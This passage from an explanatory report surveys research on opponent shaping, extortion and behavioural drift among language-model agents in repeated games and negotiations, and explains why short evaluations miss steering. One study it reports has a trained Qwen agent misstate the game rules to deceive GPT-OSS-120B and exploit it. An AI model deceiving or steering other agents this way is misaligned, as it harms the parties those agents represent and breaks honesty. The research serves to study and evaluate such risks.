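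Rewarding the steering agent for the sum of both payoffs worked less well. This reward gave it an incentive to cooperate whatever its partner did, so the equilibrium shifted to the steering agent cooperating while its partner defected. A co-player rewarded for the joint outcome still needs an incentive to withhold cooperation from a partner that defects.

### How far the ShapeLLM results reach

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model in games with two players and two moves, and the players did not reason in text before choosing. They point out that agents able to talk could signal their intentions or negotiate, which might make steering easier or harder. They also leave open whether larger models would be harder to steer or better at steering others.

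ShapeLLM's tests paired each steering agent with the partner it had trained alongside, whereas Khan and colleagues' Shaper had to steer newly initialised learners. ShapeLLM's results show that a language model can lead a learner into a bad position during joint training. They do not show that a trained steering agent could do the same to a learner it had not encountered before.

The experimenters also adjusted the steering agent's training settings for each game and partner, because results under the default settings varied widely between runs. In Matching Pennies, they made the naive learners' update steps ten times smaller than in the other games, because the learners otherwise settled on predictable moves. The smaller steps may have made these learners easier to beat.

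### Extorting a network that adapts in context

ShapeLLM requires a partner whose weights change while the two agents interact. An agent with fixed weights can still adapt to the history in its context, and Weis and colleagues showed in small recurrent networks that a co-player can also extort agents that adapt this way.

The networks had learned from matches against randomly drawn strategies to identify the kind of partner they faced and settle on the best reply. Cooperating was the best reply only to partners that tended to cooperate in return, so a co-player could extort such a network by cooperating just often enough to make it cooperate.

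Weis and colleagues tested this with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with their own training method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI network learns to predict the sequence of moves and payoffs in a match. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and raises the probability of moves that do well in the simulation.

With each method, Weis and colleagues froze a network that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. The new network earned about 0.9 points per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, in a game where mutual cooperation gives 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. Neither network exceeded the most that extortion can yield, which is 1.5 on this scale, whereas ShapeLLM did exceed the limit on its own scale. The PPI network's strategy looked like regular extortion. The A2C network's strategy was more irregular, and the researchers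 think it may have found a complex way to exploit weaknesses of that particular opponent.

Whether this carries over to language models depends on how they adapt. Weis and colleagues trained their networks to look for the best reply, the tendency that extortion exploits. A language model might instead copy its partner's last move. In a long match against such a copier, an extortioner earns only the payoff for mutual defection. Its strategy gives it the larger share of any surplus above that payoff, but copying keeps the two players' shares equal, so the surplus must be zero.

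### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Two fixed extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff when they play each other. But when Weis and colleagues took two PPI networks that had learned to extort and trained them against each other, the pair moved toward full cooperation. The networks still adapted to each other's moves during a match, so each one's attempt at extortion led the other to cooperate more, and weight updates between matches strengthened this behaviour. A2C networks also moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

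The extortion stage can arise without being set up separately. In their main experiment, Weis and colleagues trained networks from the start in a mixed pool. Each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without being told which it faced. Early in training, networks tried to extort each other at the beginning of a match and became more cooperative later in the match. By the end of training, they cooperated with each other under both training methods. They had also learned to defect against most of the fixed strategies, which did not reliably return cooperation.

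Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse into mutual defection:

- **Known partners.** The experimenters told each network at the start of a match whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and in the latter case exactly which strategy. The network no longer had to infer anything from its partner's moves.
- **No variety.** The networks trained only against another learner. They had no reason to develop a general ability to adapt to different partners. (For PPI, the experimenters also replaced the matches used for pretraining with random moves, so this comparison changed more than the pool of partners.)

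If a network does not adapt to its partner's moves, the partner cannot influence it and so has no reason to cooperate with it. In these experiments, the ability to adapt exposed a network to extortion, but it also led two networks to cooperate. A developer who made an agent ignore its partners' behaviour would protect it from steering, but could also lose this cooperation.

### Advantage Alignment and language models that reciprocate

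Opponent shaping can also produce an agent that is hard to exploit and still cooperates. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, introduced a simpler way to compute a steering update. They assume that a partner is more likely to choose moves that are worth more to it in the long run, so a steering agent can influence the partner by changing what the partner's moves are worth.

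*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models. LOLA would have been impractical because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment changes only the weight given to each move in an ordinary reinforcement-learning update.

That weight is normally the move's *advantage*, meaning how much better the player does from that round on than it would on average. Let A₁(t) be the agent's own advantage in round t and A₂(t) its partner's. The agent's move in round t then gets the weight

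A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S(t), where S(t) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k.

A positive weight makes the move more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less so. The sum S(t) measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. Because γ is below 1, recent rounds count for more. The parameter β sets the strength of the extra term.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and cooperating in the third round has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's advantage was 1 in both earlier rounds, S is 1.71 and the extra term is 4.6. The total weight is then 3.6, so the agent learns to cooperate in that situation even though its own advantage is negative. If its advantage was −1 in both earlier rounds, the total weight is −5.6 and the agent learns to withhold cooperation. Under this rule, the agent learns to help its partner when the interaction has gone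 well for the agent and to hurt its partner when it has gone badly.

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model playing against itself. In all three games, every model ended up with the payoffs of greedy play, even where it had begun more cooperatively. They then used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen 2.5 7B.

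One of the games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In another, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values it at 1. Each sends one free-form message, and then both state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they get shares in proportion to their requests. Both then see the hands and requests before the next round.

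The players do best together when they tell the truth and leave all the coins to whoever values them more. Both players get the winning hand equally often, so each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5.

In the table, greedy agents are models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, while cooperative agents learned to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs.

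| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agent lost only slightly to a greedy partner, while the cooperative agent lost heavily. It also took more than its share from the cooperative agent. It did the same in the third game, where players divided hats, books and balls without talking, earning 134 points per round to an unconditional cooperator's 102.7. The agent had learned to deter greed, but it was unfair to a partner that never objected.

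In further runs without the extra term, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0, and play in the other two games also became greedy. Instructions were a poor substitute for training. A model told to play tit-for-tat roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the two bargaining games.

The training was not fully reliable either. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The 41.6 in the table includes these runs, which implies an average of about 46 for the other six. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed output. The method also requires the other player's payoffs during training, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

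### Tests against larger models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of a trained opponent-shaping agent against a large deployed language model. In the closest experiment, Piche and colleagues trained an ordinary learner, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent, to maximise its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed.

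The agent did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept widening. It sometimes misstated the rules. For example, when it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In a transcript that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not include the possibility that its partner was deceiving it.

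The result was similar against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model, although the cost of access limited that experiment to a single run. Both targets ran at low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold at higher settings. Each run took only about 56 hours on one graphics processor, plus about $300 in access fees for GPT-5 nano.

The larger models clearly lost out, but it is less clear that the agent steered them. Their weights did not change, so the agent could have influenced their later behaviour only through the history of a ten-round game. The average payoffs do not show whether the models gave up more in later rounds than in the first. A model that believed the same false claim in every round would lose just as much without changing its behaviour.

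Piche and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on their own Advantage Alignment agents, whose weights were also fixed. The new learner found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. This resembles the unbending strategies described earlier, where a fixed partner makes fairness the most profitable choice. But the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B favours the Advantage Alignment agents, because they had trained on this game.

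*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests that specialised training can give a model an advantage over much larger ones in bargaining. A trained model with 30 billion parameters extracted more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. During training, it progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated verbal persuasion. This is evidence of negotiating skill, but it doesn't show whether the model can change how a partner behaves over repeated dealings.

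A direct test of steering would need a target that adapts. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proposes language-model agents that simulate their opponents to adapt during repeated negotiations. If such an agent looks for the best reply to the partner it infers, a co-player might be able to extort it, as Weis and colleagues' new networks extorted the frozen ones.

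## How language-model agents change over long interactions with other agents

Language models also change each other's behaviour without being trained to do so. Five studies published between May and October 2026 followed language-model agents through repeated interactions with one another, and one of the studies also used fixed strategies as partners. The agents' weights stayed the same during each interaction, so any change in behaviour came through the history or notes they read.

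An agent that behaves differently in round 100 than in round 1 has drifted, but its partner may not be the cause. *Drift from length* is change that would have happened over the same number of rounds with any ordinary partner. For example, an agent's own earlier messages may fill its context, and it may keep writing similar ones. *Drift caused by a partner* is the part that depends on who the partner is or how it plays. A tester can separate the two by running the same agent for the same number of rounds with a different partner.

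The buyer's agent in the earlier parts-supply example lowered its opening demand from 50 of the 100 euros to 30. Suppose that, over the same ten weeks with a supplier that always offers an even split, its opening demand falls to 42 euros. Then 8 euros of the original 20-euro drop are due to the length of the interaction, and the other 12 are due to the first supplier's conduct.

### Debates that become more agreeable

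In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms and the death penalty. Each debate lasted 20 turns. They prompted one agent to support a proposal and the other to oppose it, and both could read the conversation so far. The seven models, most of them small or low-cost versions, were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. They debated each other and copies of themselves.

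Another language model scored how much each message agreed with the previous one, from −1 for direct rejection to 1 for explicit endorsement. The average rose from 0.279 in the first turns to 0.688 in turns 18 to 20. Over the same period, rebuttals fell from 16% of the argumentative content to 6%. In a debate on school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model eventually stopped arguing and exchanged compliments.

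Debate length alone could explain this rise. Scores rose for all six models that Ko and Geiping list, by between 0.11 (Nemotron, which already started at 0.80) and 0.70 (Qwen 3.5). They treat the rise as a background trend and look elsewhere for the influence of particular partners. But every debate included a partner, and two copies of an agreeable model can encourage each other, so the trend does not show what an agent would do over 20 turns with a partner that never agreed.

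Agents that became friendlier in tone did not always change their positions. After every turn, the agents rated statements about the topic from 1 to 5. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward the middle of the scale from both sides, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. The agents had no payoffs to lose, so their growing agreement does not count as concession.

### How one model pulls another

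To measure a partner's influence, Ko and Geiping compared how a model's debates ended with different partners. They converted each agent's final message into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. For a given topic, let s(A) be where model A ends up when it debates a copy of itself, s(B) where model B ends up with its own copy, and m where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is then

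(m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / ‖s(B) − s(A)‖².

The pull is 0 if A has not moved toward B's usual endpoint and 1 if it has moved all the way there.

| Model | Average pull toward its partners | Number of partners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.59 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 5 |

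Claude Haiku shifted least and had the strongest pull on the other models. When it debated Nemotron, GPT-4o mini or Gemini Flash, the pull on the other model was about 0.5 higher than the pull on Claude Haiku. Against Qwen 3.5, the two pulls were almost equal. GPT-4.1 nano appears to shift most easily, but it debated only GPT-4o mini.

The differences between models are better evidence than the size of the pull, because the average pull would be somewhat above zero even if partners had no influence. An agent's final message varies from run to run, and the formula measures both A's movement and the direction of B from the same point, s(A). If s(A) happens to be unusual, a repeat of the same debate will tend to look like movement toward B.

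Particular habits also passed between models. When Claude Haiku debated its own copy, about 33% of its argumentative content was commentary on the conversation, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. For other models, this share was on average 15 percentage points higher when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated their own copies. No other opponent raised it by more than 4 points.

Ko and Geiping also compared how quickly a model became agreeable with a given partner and with a copy of itself. From early to late turns, agreement rose by 0.30 more on average with GPT-4o mini than with the copy, and by 0.06 less with Grok or Nemotron. The speed of the drift therefore depended on the partner, although they give no margins of error for these figures.

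### Longer recall and lost cooperation

When agents play for payoffs, a long shared history can push them toward conflict. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models play copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. In the traveller's dilemma, each player claims an amount of money and can gain by claiming slightly less than the other. In the trust game, a player benefits from trusting its partner only if the partner reciprocates.

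The agents were instructed to aim for a high total over the long run, and they knew that another round would follow with 99% probability. Matches could last up to 500 rounds, though if each round really had a 1% chance of being the last, the average length would have been about 100. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. The table gives some of the resulting cooperation rates.

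| Model and game | Recall of 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, public goods | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |
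| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 51% | 33% | 7% |

Longer recall reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game, for example, fell only from 38% to 35%. Liu and colleagues class the other 10 combinations as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or above. (The averages they publish meet that threshold in only nine combinations, counting recall of two rounds or more.)

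Resistance depended on the game as well as the model. Llama-3.3-70B came closest to resisting the effect in every game, with near-total cooperation in three, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma but almost never in the public goods game with 80 rounds of recall. A tester who used only the prisoner's dilemma would have judged five of the seven models safe from this effect.

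Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both then stay in the agents' prompts and encourage further defection. A defection stays in the prompt for the length of the agents' recall, whether that is two rounds or 80. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they lose cooperative intent more than they grow suspicious. Words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent with long recall as with short, but words about trust and cooperation became rarer, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B.

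### The content of the record

A longer prompt might impair a model's play whatever the prompt contains. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave agents in the trust game an 80-round history in which only the two most recent rounds were real and the other 78 were invented records of mutual cooperation. The prompt was as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. It recovered less when more of the history was real.

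The content of the history therefore caused most of the decline, so a co-player could plausibly steer an agent through that history. But the experimenters invented both players' moves, and a real co-player controls only its own.

Both players in the main matches were copies of one model with the same recall, so those matches do not show which player caused the decline in cooperation. Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that could recall two rounds with a copy that could recall 80. In the trust game, the short-recall copy of Llama-4-Scout cooperated 28 percentage points more than its partner, and the pair cooperated less than two short-recall copies did. In a three-player public goods game, a single short-recall copy of GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 33 points more than its two long-recall partners. The decline therefore came mostly from the long-recall agents. These gaps compare players within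 the same match, so they do not measure how much the short-recall agent changed because of its partner.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. The 7% in the table for Llama-3.3-70B comes from agents that reasoned in text before choosing. When the same model gave only its decision, it cooperated in every round. The gaps for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Gemma-3-12B were 77 and 65 percentage points. Each model's figures come from the game where its gap was largest, so they overstate the typical effect.

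Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of recall, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma. They chose the examples by reasoning style, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. High cooperation between copies of the model also doesn't show how it would treat a partner that defects. If it kept cooperating, the partner could exploit it.

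### Extortionate and generous partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models respond to partners with fixed strategies. The partners used the four zero-determinant strategies, two extortionate and two generous, from Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's experiment with students. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each strategy, on the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoff scale. The model could see the current match but not earlier ones. Only the partner's strategy differed between conditions, so match length cannot explain differences in cooperation between them.

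Three of the five models were small *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering. On average, these three models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous strategies than with extortionate ones. The gap was 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 2 for Olmo-3-7B. The students in the earlier experiment, who played 60 rounds, had a gap of about 34 points.

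The other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, were *instruction-tuned*, meaning that developers had trained them to follow users' requests. Their average gap was −3 points. Llama cooperated 28 points more after its partner had exploited it than after a round of mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this pattern *passive compliance*.

Gemma cooperated about as much with extortionate partners as with generous ones. Its losses to an extortioner therefore come mostly from exploitation rather than steering, as an unconditional cooperator's do.

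The reasoning models often ended up in mutual defection with the extortionate strategies, which gave each side about 1 point per round. A model that always cooperated with the stronger extortioner would have averaged about 1.9 points per round in a long match. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows one cause of the defection. It let p be the probability that its partner would cooperate, and calculated that cooperating was worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1, which makes defecting better for every value of p.

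The calculation is correct for a single round, but it treats p as fixed, as a naive learner does, although the partner's next move depended on Qwen3-8B's last move. Jung and colleagues call this short-horizon optimisation.

When the prompt included a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, Qwen3-8B's gap between generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points. It now kept cooperating with generous strategies, but its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed quickly. Llama did not improve. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore greatly change the result of such a test, at least for some models.

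Jung and colleagues found a similar contrast in groups of five copies of one model. In each episode, every pair played a ten-round match. The agents did not know whom they were playing, but they saw total counts of past cooperation and defection. In some groups, two of the five agents were instructed to keep cooperating. Among reasoning models, the other three cooperated more than in a group without these persistent cooperators, but among instruction-tuned models they cooperated less overall. The interactions were equally long with and without the persistent cooperators, so the persistent cooperators caused the difference.

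### A covert adversary in repeated negotiations

Knowing that a partner is hostile may not be enough to protect an agent. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TASMAN, a series of negotiations between the same five parties. In each game, a company, a funding ministry and other groups negotiate five issues in a new project, such as its budget and location. Each party has private priorities and a fallback that it gets if there is no deal. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail, but has to give plausible reasons for its votes.

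Parties take turns proposing a deal, and a deal passes with four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. The adversary can therefore block an honest party's proposal only if another honest party also votes against it.

In a study by Sarker and colleagues, every agent read the transcript after each game and scored its trust in each of the others from 0 to 1. Only these scores carried over to the next game. The study compared three ways of producing them. In the first, the agent counted good and bad behaviour, and a fixed statistical rule calculated the score from those counts. In the second, the agent applied a set of five criteria, and in the third it used its own criteria. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

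The agents identified the adversary within a few games. The statistical rule did so reliably in every condition, but the best method overall depended on the model. The length of the interaction alone would not produce this result, because the agents scored the adversary and the honest parties after the same number of games.

Detection alone did not help much. Agents with trust scores had significantly better outcomes than agents without them only when their prompts also explained how to use the scores. With such guidance, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal was up to 23 percentage points higher than for agents without trust scores. This difference measures what the agents gained by remembering their partners, not how much harm the adversary did.

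Sarker and colleagues call the unused benefit of trust scores the *trust–agreement gap*. It is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with the same trust scores under any instruction, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that raises the agreement rate gives a minimum for the gap. If a model reached deals in 50% of games without guidance and 70% with it, using the same scores, the gap would be at least 20 percentage points, and at least 40% of the failed negotiations would have been avoidable.

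More agreement is not always better for the agent. In Sarker and colleagues' baseline runs, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of games when it did not reason first, but its invalid-deal rate was 67.8%. A deal was invalid if a party accepted less than its own fallback. With reasoning, the model reached a deal in 95.5% of games and the invalid-deal rate was 14.7%. Gemini reached a deal in only 47% of games but never accepted an invalid one. An adversary that wanted bad deals instead of no deals might have done well against the most agreeable model.

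### Drift that reverses and drift that grows

Of these studies, *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent models. It simulated populations of 104 agents in a network where each agent had about six neighbours. A few agents were extremists, prompted to hold a fixed extreme position and recruit others to it. The ordinary agents had varied personalities and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. After each round, they wrote a diary entry about their latest answers, and in the next round they read all their earlier entries.

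In an election scenario with five extremists, Chen and colleagues used the same model for every agent in each run. The table shows how far the ordinary agents' average answer had moved toward the extremists' position since a survey taken before the first round. Runs stopped once answers had nearly settled, or after five rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
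| GPT-5.5 | 2.79 | 2.72 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.78 | 2.83 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.82 | 2.80 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.46 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

In the first round, the Claude agents moved almost as far as the others. They then moved most of the way back, even though the extremists kept campaigning. For the whole population, including the extremists, the figure fell from 2.53 to 0.90. Chen and colleagues found no refusals in any of the runs, so refusals do not explain the reversal.

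It is uncertain what made Claude different, for two reasons. In each run, the extremists used the same model as the other agents, so the Claude agents may have been harder to persuade or the Claude extremists may have been less persuasive. The other three runs ended after only two rounds, so it is unknown whether those agents would have drifted back later.

In a financial-crisis scenario, run only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drift toward panic instead grew in every one of the five rounds. Positions were still shifting at the end of the runs with one and five extremists. The number of extremists made almost no difference to the size of the shift. Ordinary agents ended up 2.79 points closer to the extreme position with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten.

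One extremist may have been enough because its message could spread through the network. The extremists may also have mattered little, since the scenario itself described mortgage defaults and hidden bank losses, and the agents kept rereading diaries of their own growing alarm. Chen and colleagues compared the results with a survey taken before any interaction. They did not run the opinion scenarios for the same number of rounds without extremists, so the number of rounds alone could have produced much of the drift.

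A third scenario, about an epidemic, gives some evidence of partner influence. When agents could stop passing the message on, extremists in the best-connected positions moved the ordinary agents by 3.62 points, compared with 3.08 for extremists in random positions. Position made no difference when agents never stopped passing the message on.

### Defectors in a cooperative population

Chen and colleagues ran their prisoner's dilemma both with and without extremists, which were prompted to exploit trust and never forgive. Every agent played each of its neighbours once per round for five rounds. With GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate across the population was 95.4% without extremists and 83.0% with them. With GLM-4.7, it fell from 77.9% to 65.4% when extremists were included.

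Part of this drop comes from the extremists' own defection. If there were five extremists, as in the standard set-up, and they never cooperated, the ordinary GPT-5.5 agents must have cooperated in about 87% of their games, 8 percentage points less than in the run without extremists. But only about 5% of their games were against extremists. Even if the ordinary agents had defected in all of those, their cooperation rate would have fallen by less than 5 points, so they must also have defected more against each other. The same calculation for GLM-4.7 gives a drop of about 9 points, of which games against extremists could explain at most 4.

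The agents' memory probably explains this difference. Each agent saw its last three rounds with the current opponent and kept a private note of at most two sentences about all its games. The prompt included an instruction to state in this note whether cooperation or defection felt safer. After a bad experience with an extremist, one agent wrote that cooperation felt unsafe, and it read that note before its games with everyone else. A hostile partner can therefore change how an agent treats partners that have done nothing wrong. Runs with and without extremists all lasted five rounds, so length does not explain the difference.

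### Fixed plans and adaptive co-players

None of the co-players in these studies tracked how an agent was changing and adjusted their own behaviour to push it further. Jung and colleagues' extortioners followed a fixed rule, and Chen and colleagues' extremists kept to a fixed position. Sarker and colleagues' adversary could vary its tactics, but its goal was to block agreements, not to change how the others would negotiate later. The models in the debates and in Liu and colleagues' games had no goal of influencing their partner's later behaviour. A partner that deliberately steered an agent might therefore cause more drift than these studies found.

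An adaptive co-player might exploit several of the weaknesses that these studies found in agents. It could choose a partner that is easy to influence, induce an early defection that stays in the agent's record, or repeat its message to agents that don't drift back to their earlier behaviour. It is unknown whether these tactics would succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reversal shows that persistence is not always enough, and the reasoning models in Jung and colleagues' study responded to extortion by defecting.

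The studies also leave out combinations of conditions that would matter in practice. In the longest matches, which were in Liu and colleagues' games, agents chose moves without talking to each other, and the debates had no payoffs. A supplier's agent that deals with the same buyer for a year could both talk and make offers with payoffs attached, and could learn which messages and offers make the buyer give way.

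## Why short evaluations miss steering

A short evaluation can miss steering because it ends before the partner has had time to change the agent's behaviour. A tester can run a longer match by playing the agent against a long recording of a partner's moves, but this can miss steering too. The recorded moves stay the same whatever the agent does, so the partner cannot reward the agent for giving in or punish it for resisting.

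### A partner that waits for 40 rounds

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It cooperates in the first round, and in each later round if its partner has cooperated in more than half of all past rounds. The partner cooperates for 40 rounds and then always defects.

| Length of match | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 3.0 | 3.0 |
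| 40 rounds | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 80 rounds | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 200 rounds | 1.2 | 2.2 |

When the partner starts to defect, the partner's record is perfect, so the agent keeps cooperating for another 40 rounds. In each of those rounds, the agent gets 0 and the partner gets 5. After round 80, the partner has cooperated in exactly half of the rounds. The agent then starts to defect, and both get 1 per round from then on.

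A tester who stopped after 20 or 40 rounds would report stable cooperation. Tit-for-tat would have made the same moves up to that point, so the tester could not use the record to tell the two agents apart. Over 80 rounds, tit-for-tat would have earned 1.99 per round instead of 1.5, because it stops cooperating one round after its partner does.

A very long match can also hide the effect of steering if the tester reports only per-round averages. For example, if the partner is 200 points ahead after round 80 and its lead never changes after that, its average lead is 2.5 points per round over 80 rounds, 1.0 over 200 and 0.1 over 2,000.

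A short test can still expose this agent if the tester picks a different partner. Suppose the partner cooperates in the first two rounds and then alternates between defecting and cooperating. Its cooperation rate stays above one half, so the agent never stops cooperating. Over 20 rounds, the agent averages 1.65 and the partner 3.90. Test length matters most when a partner must give something up before it gains, as ShapeLLM's steering agent did when it cooperated heavily early in training.

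### What a recording leaves out

A tester could save the partner's moves from the 80-round match, 40 cooperations followed by 40 defections, and replay them to test other agents. An agent that always defects would then earn 3.00 per round, more than any other agent could.

Whether always defecting is a good strategy depends on how the partner would have responded to it. An unforgiving partner would have produced the same recording. Such a partner cooperates for 40 rounds only if the agent does too, and it defects forever after any defection. The table compares average payoffs over 80 rounds.

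| Agent | Against the recording | Against the unforgiving partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates while the partner's record is above half | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Always defects | 3.00 | 1.05 |

The agent that does best on the recording does worst in the live match. The recording is accurate for the other two agents because they make the same moves as the original agent until the partner has switched to permanent defection. In general, a recording is reliable only up to the first round in which the new agent moves differently from the original, because after that the partner might have moved differently too.

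Tests of agents that learn have the same problem. In the replay, for example, Lee and colleagues' naive learner cooperated far less than it had in the live match with DUOS.

### External regret and policy regret

External regret, the measure behind no-regret learning, keeps the partner's moves fixed, as a recording does. *Policy regret* also counts how the partner would have reacted to different moves. Let b₁, …, bₜ be the agent's moves up to round t, and let uₜ(b₁, …, bₜ) be its payoff in that round. The payoff depends on the earlier moves because the partner may have reacted to them. For a match of T rounds,

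policy regret = max over b of Σ [uₜ(b, …, b) − uₜ(b₁, …, bₜ)]

Policy regret compares what the agent earned in total with what it would have earned by playing b from the start, including the partner's reactions to b. If the partner does not react, policy regret equals external regret.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the term policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They object that external regret compares the agent's results with those of an impossible situation, in which the agent makes different moves but its partner still responds to the original ones. An agent could even achieve low external regret by making its alternatives worse. For example, if the partner always answers some action by making every action in the next round equally bad, an agent that repeats this action has almost no external regret but has learned nothing useful.

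In the 80-round match, the agent earned 120 points, and always defecting would have earned 240 against the same moves by the partner. Its external regret is therefore 120 with either partner. With the partner that follows a fixed schedule, its policy regret is also 120. With the unforgiving partner, its policy regret is 0, because always defecting would have earned 84 and always cooperating would have earned 120.

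An agent can have a policy regret of 0 and still earn less than it could have, because the formula above considers only alternatives that repeat one action. Tit-for-tat would have earned 159 against the unforgiving partner, 39 more than the agent did. Policy regret therefore depends on which alternative policies the tester considers. A tester can calculate external regret from recorded moves and known payoffs, but policy regret requires the partner's rule or new matches against that partner.

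### What an agent can guarantee against a reacting partner

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no agent can keep its policy regret low against every possible partner. Their proof uses only the agent's first move. Suppose the agent has probability p of playing a particular action first. If it does, the partner gives it a reward of 0 in every later round. If it plays any other action first, the partner gives it 1 in every later round. In a long match, the agent loses an average of about p per round compared with repeating a different action from the start. Its external regret is zero because, in each later round, every action would have earned the same reward.

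An agent with two actions must choose one of them on its first move with probability at least one half, so a partner that knows how the agent plays can make it lose half of the maximum payoff. A tester therefore cannot require low policy regret against every partner, and has to specify which partners the requirement covers.

The partner can also do this kind of damage by tracking the agent's learning. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider EXP3, a version of exponential weights for agents that observe only the payoffs of their own actions. Their partner repeats EXP3's calculations to find the probability of each action, then sets that action's loss in proportion to it. EXP3 eventually chooses evenly among its actions and keeps losing. If it had repeated any one action instead, its average loss would have shrunk toward zero.

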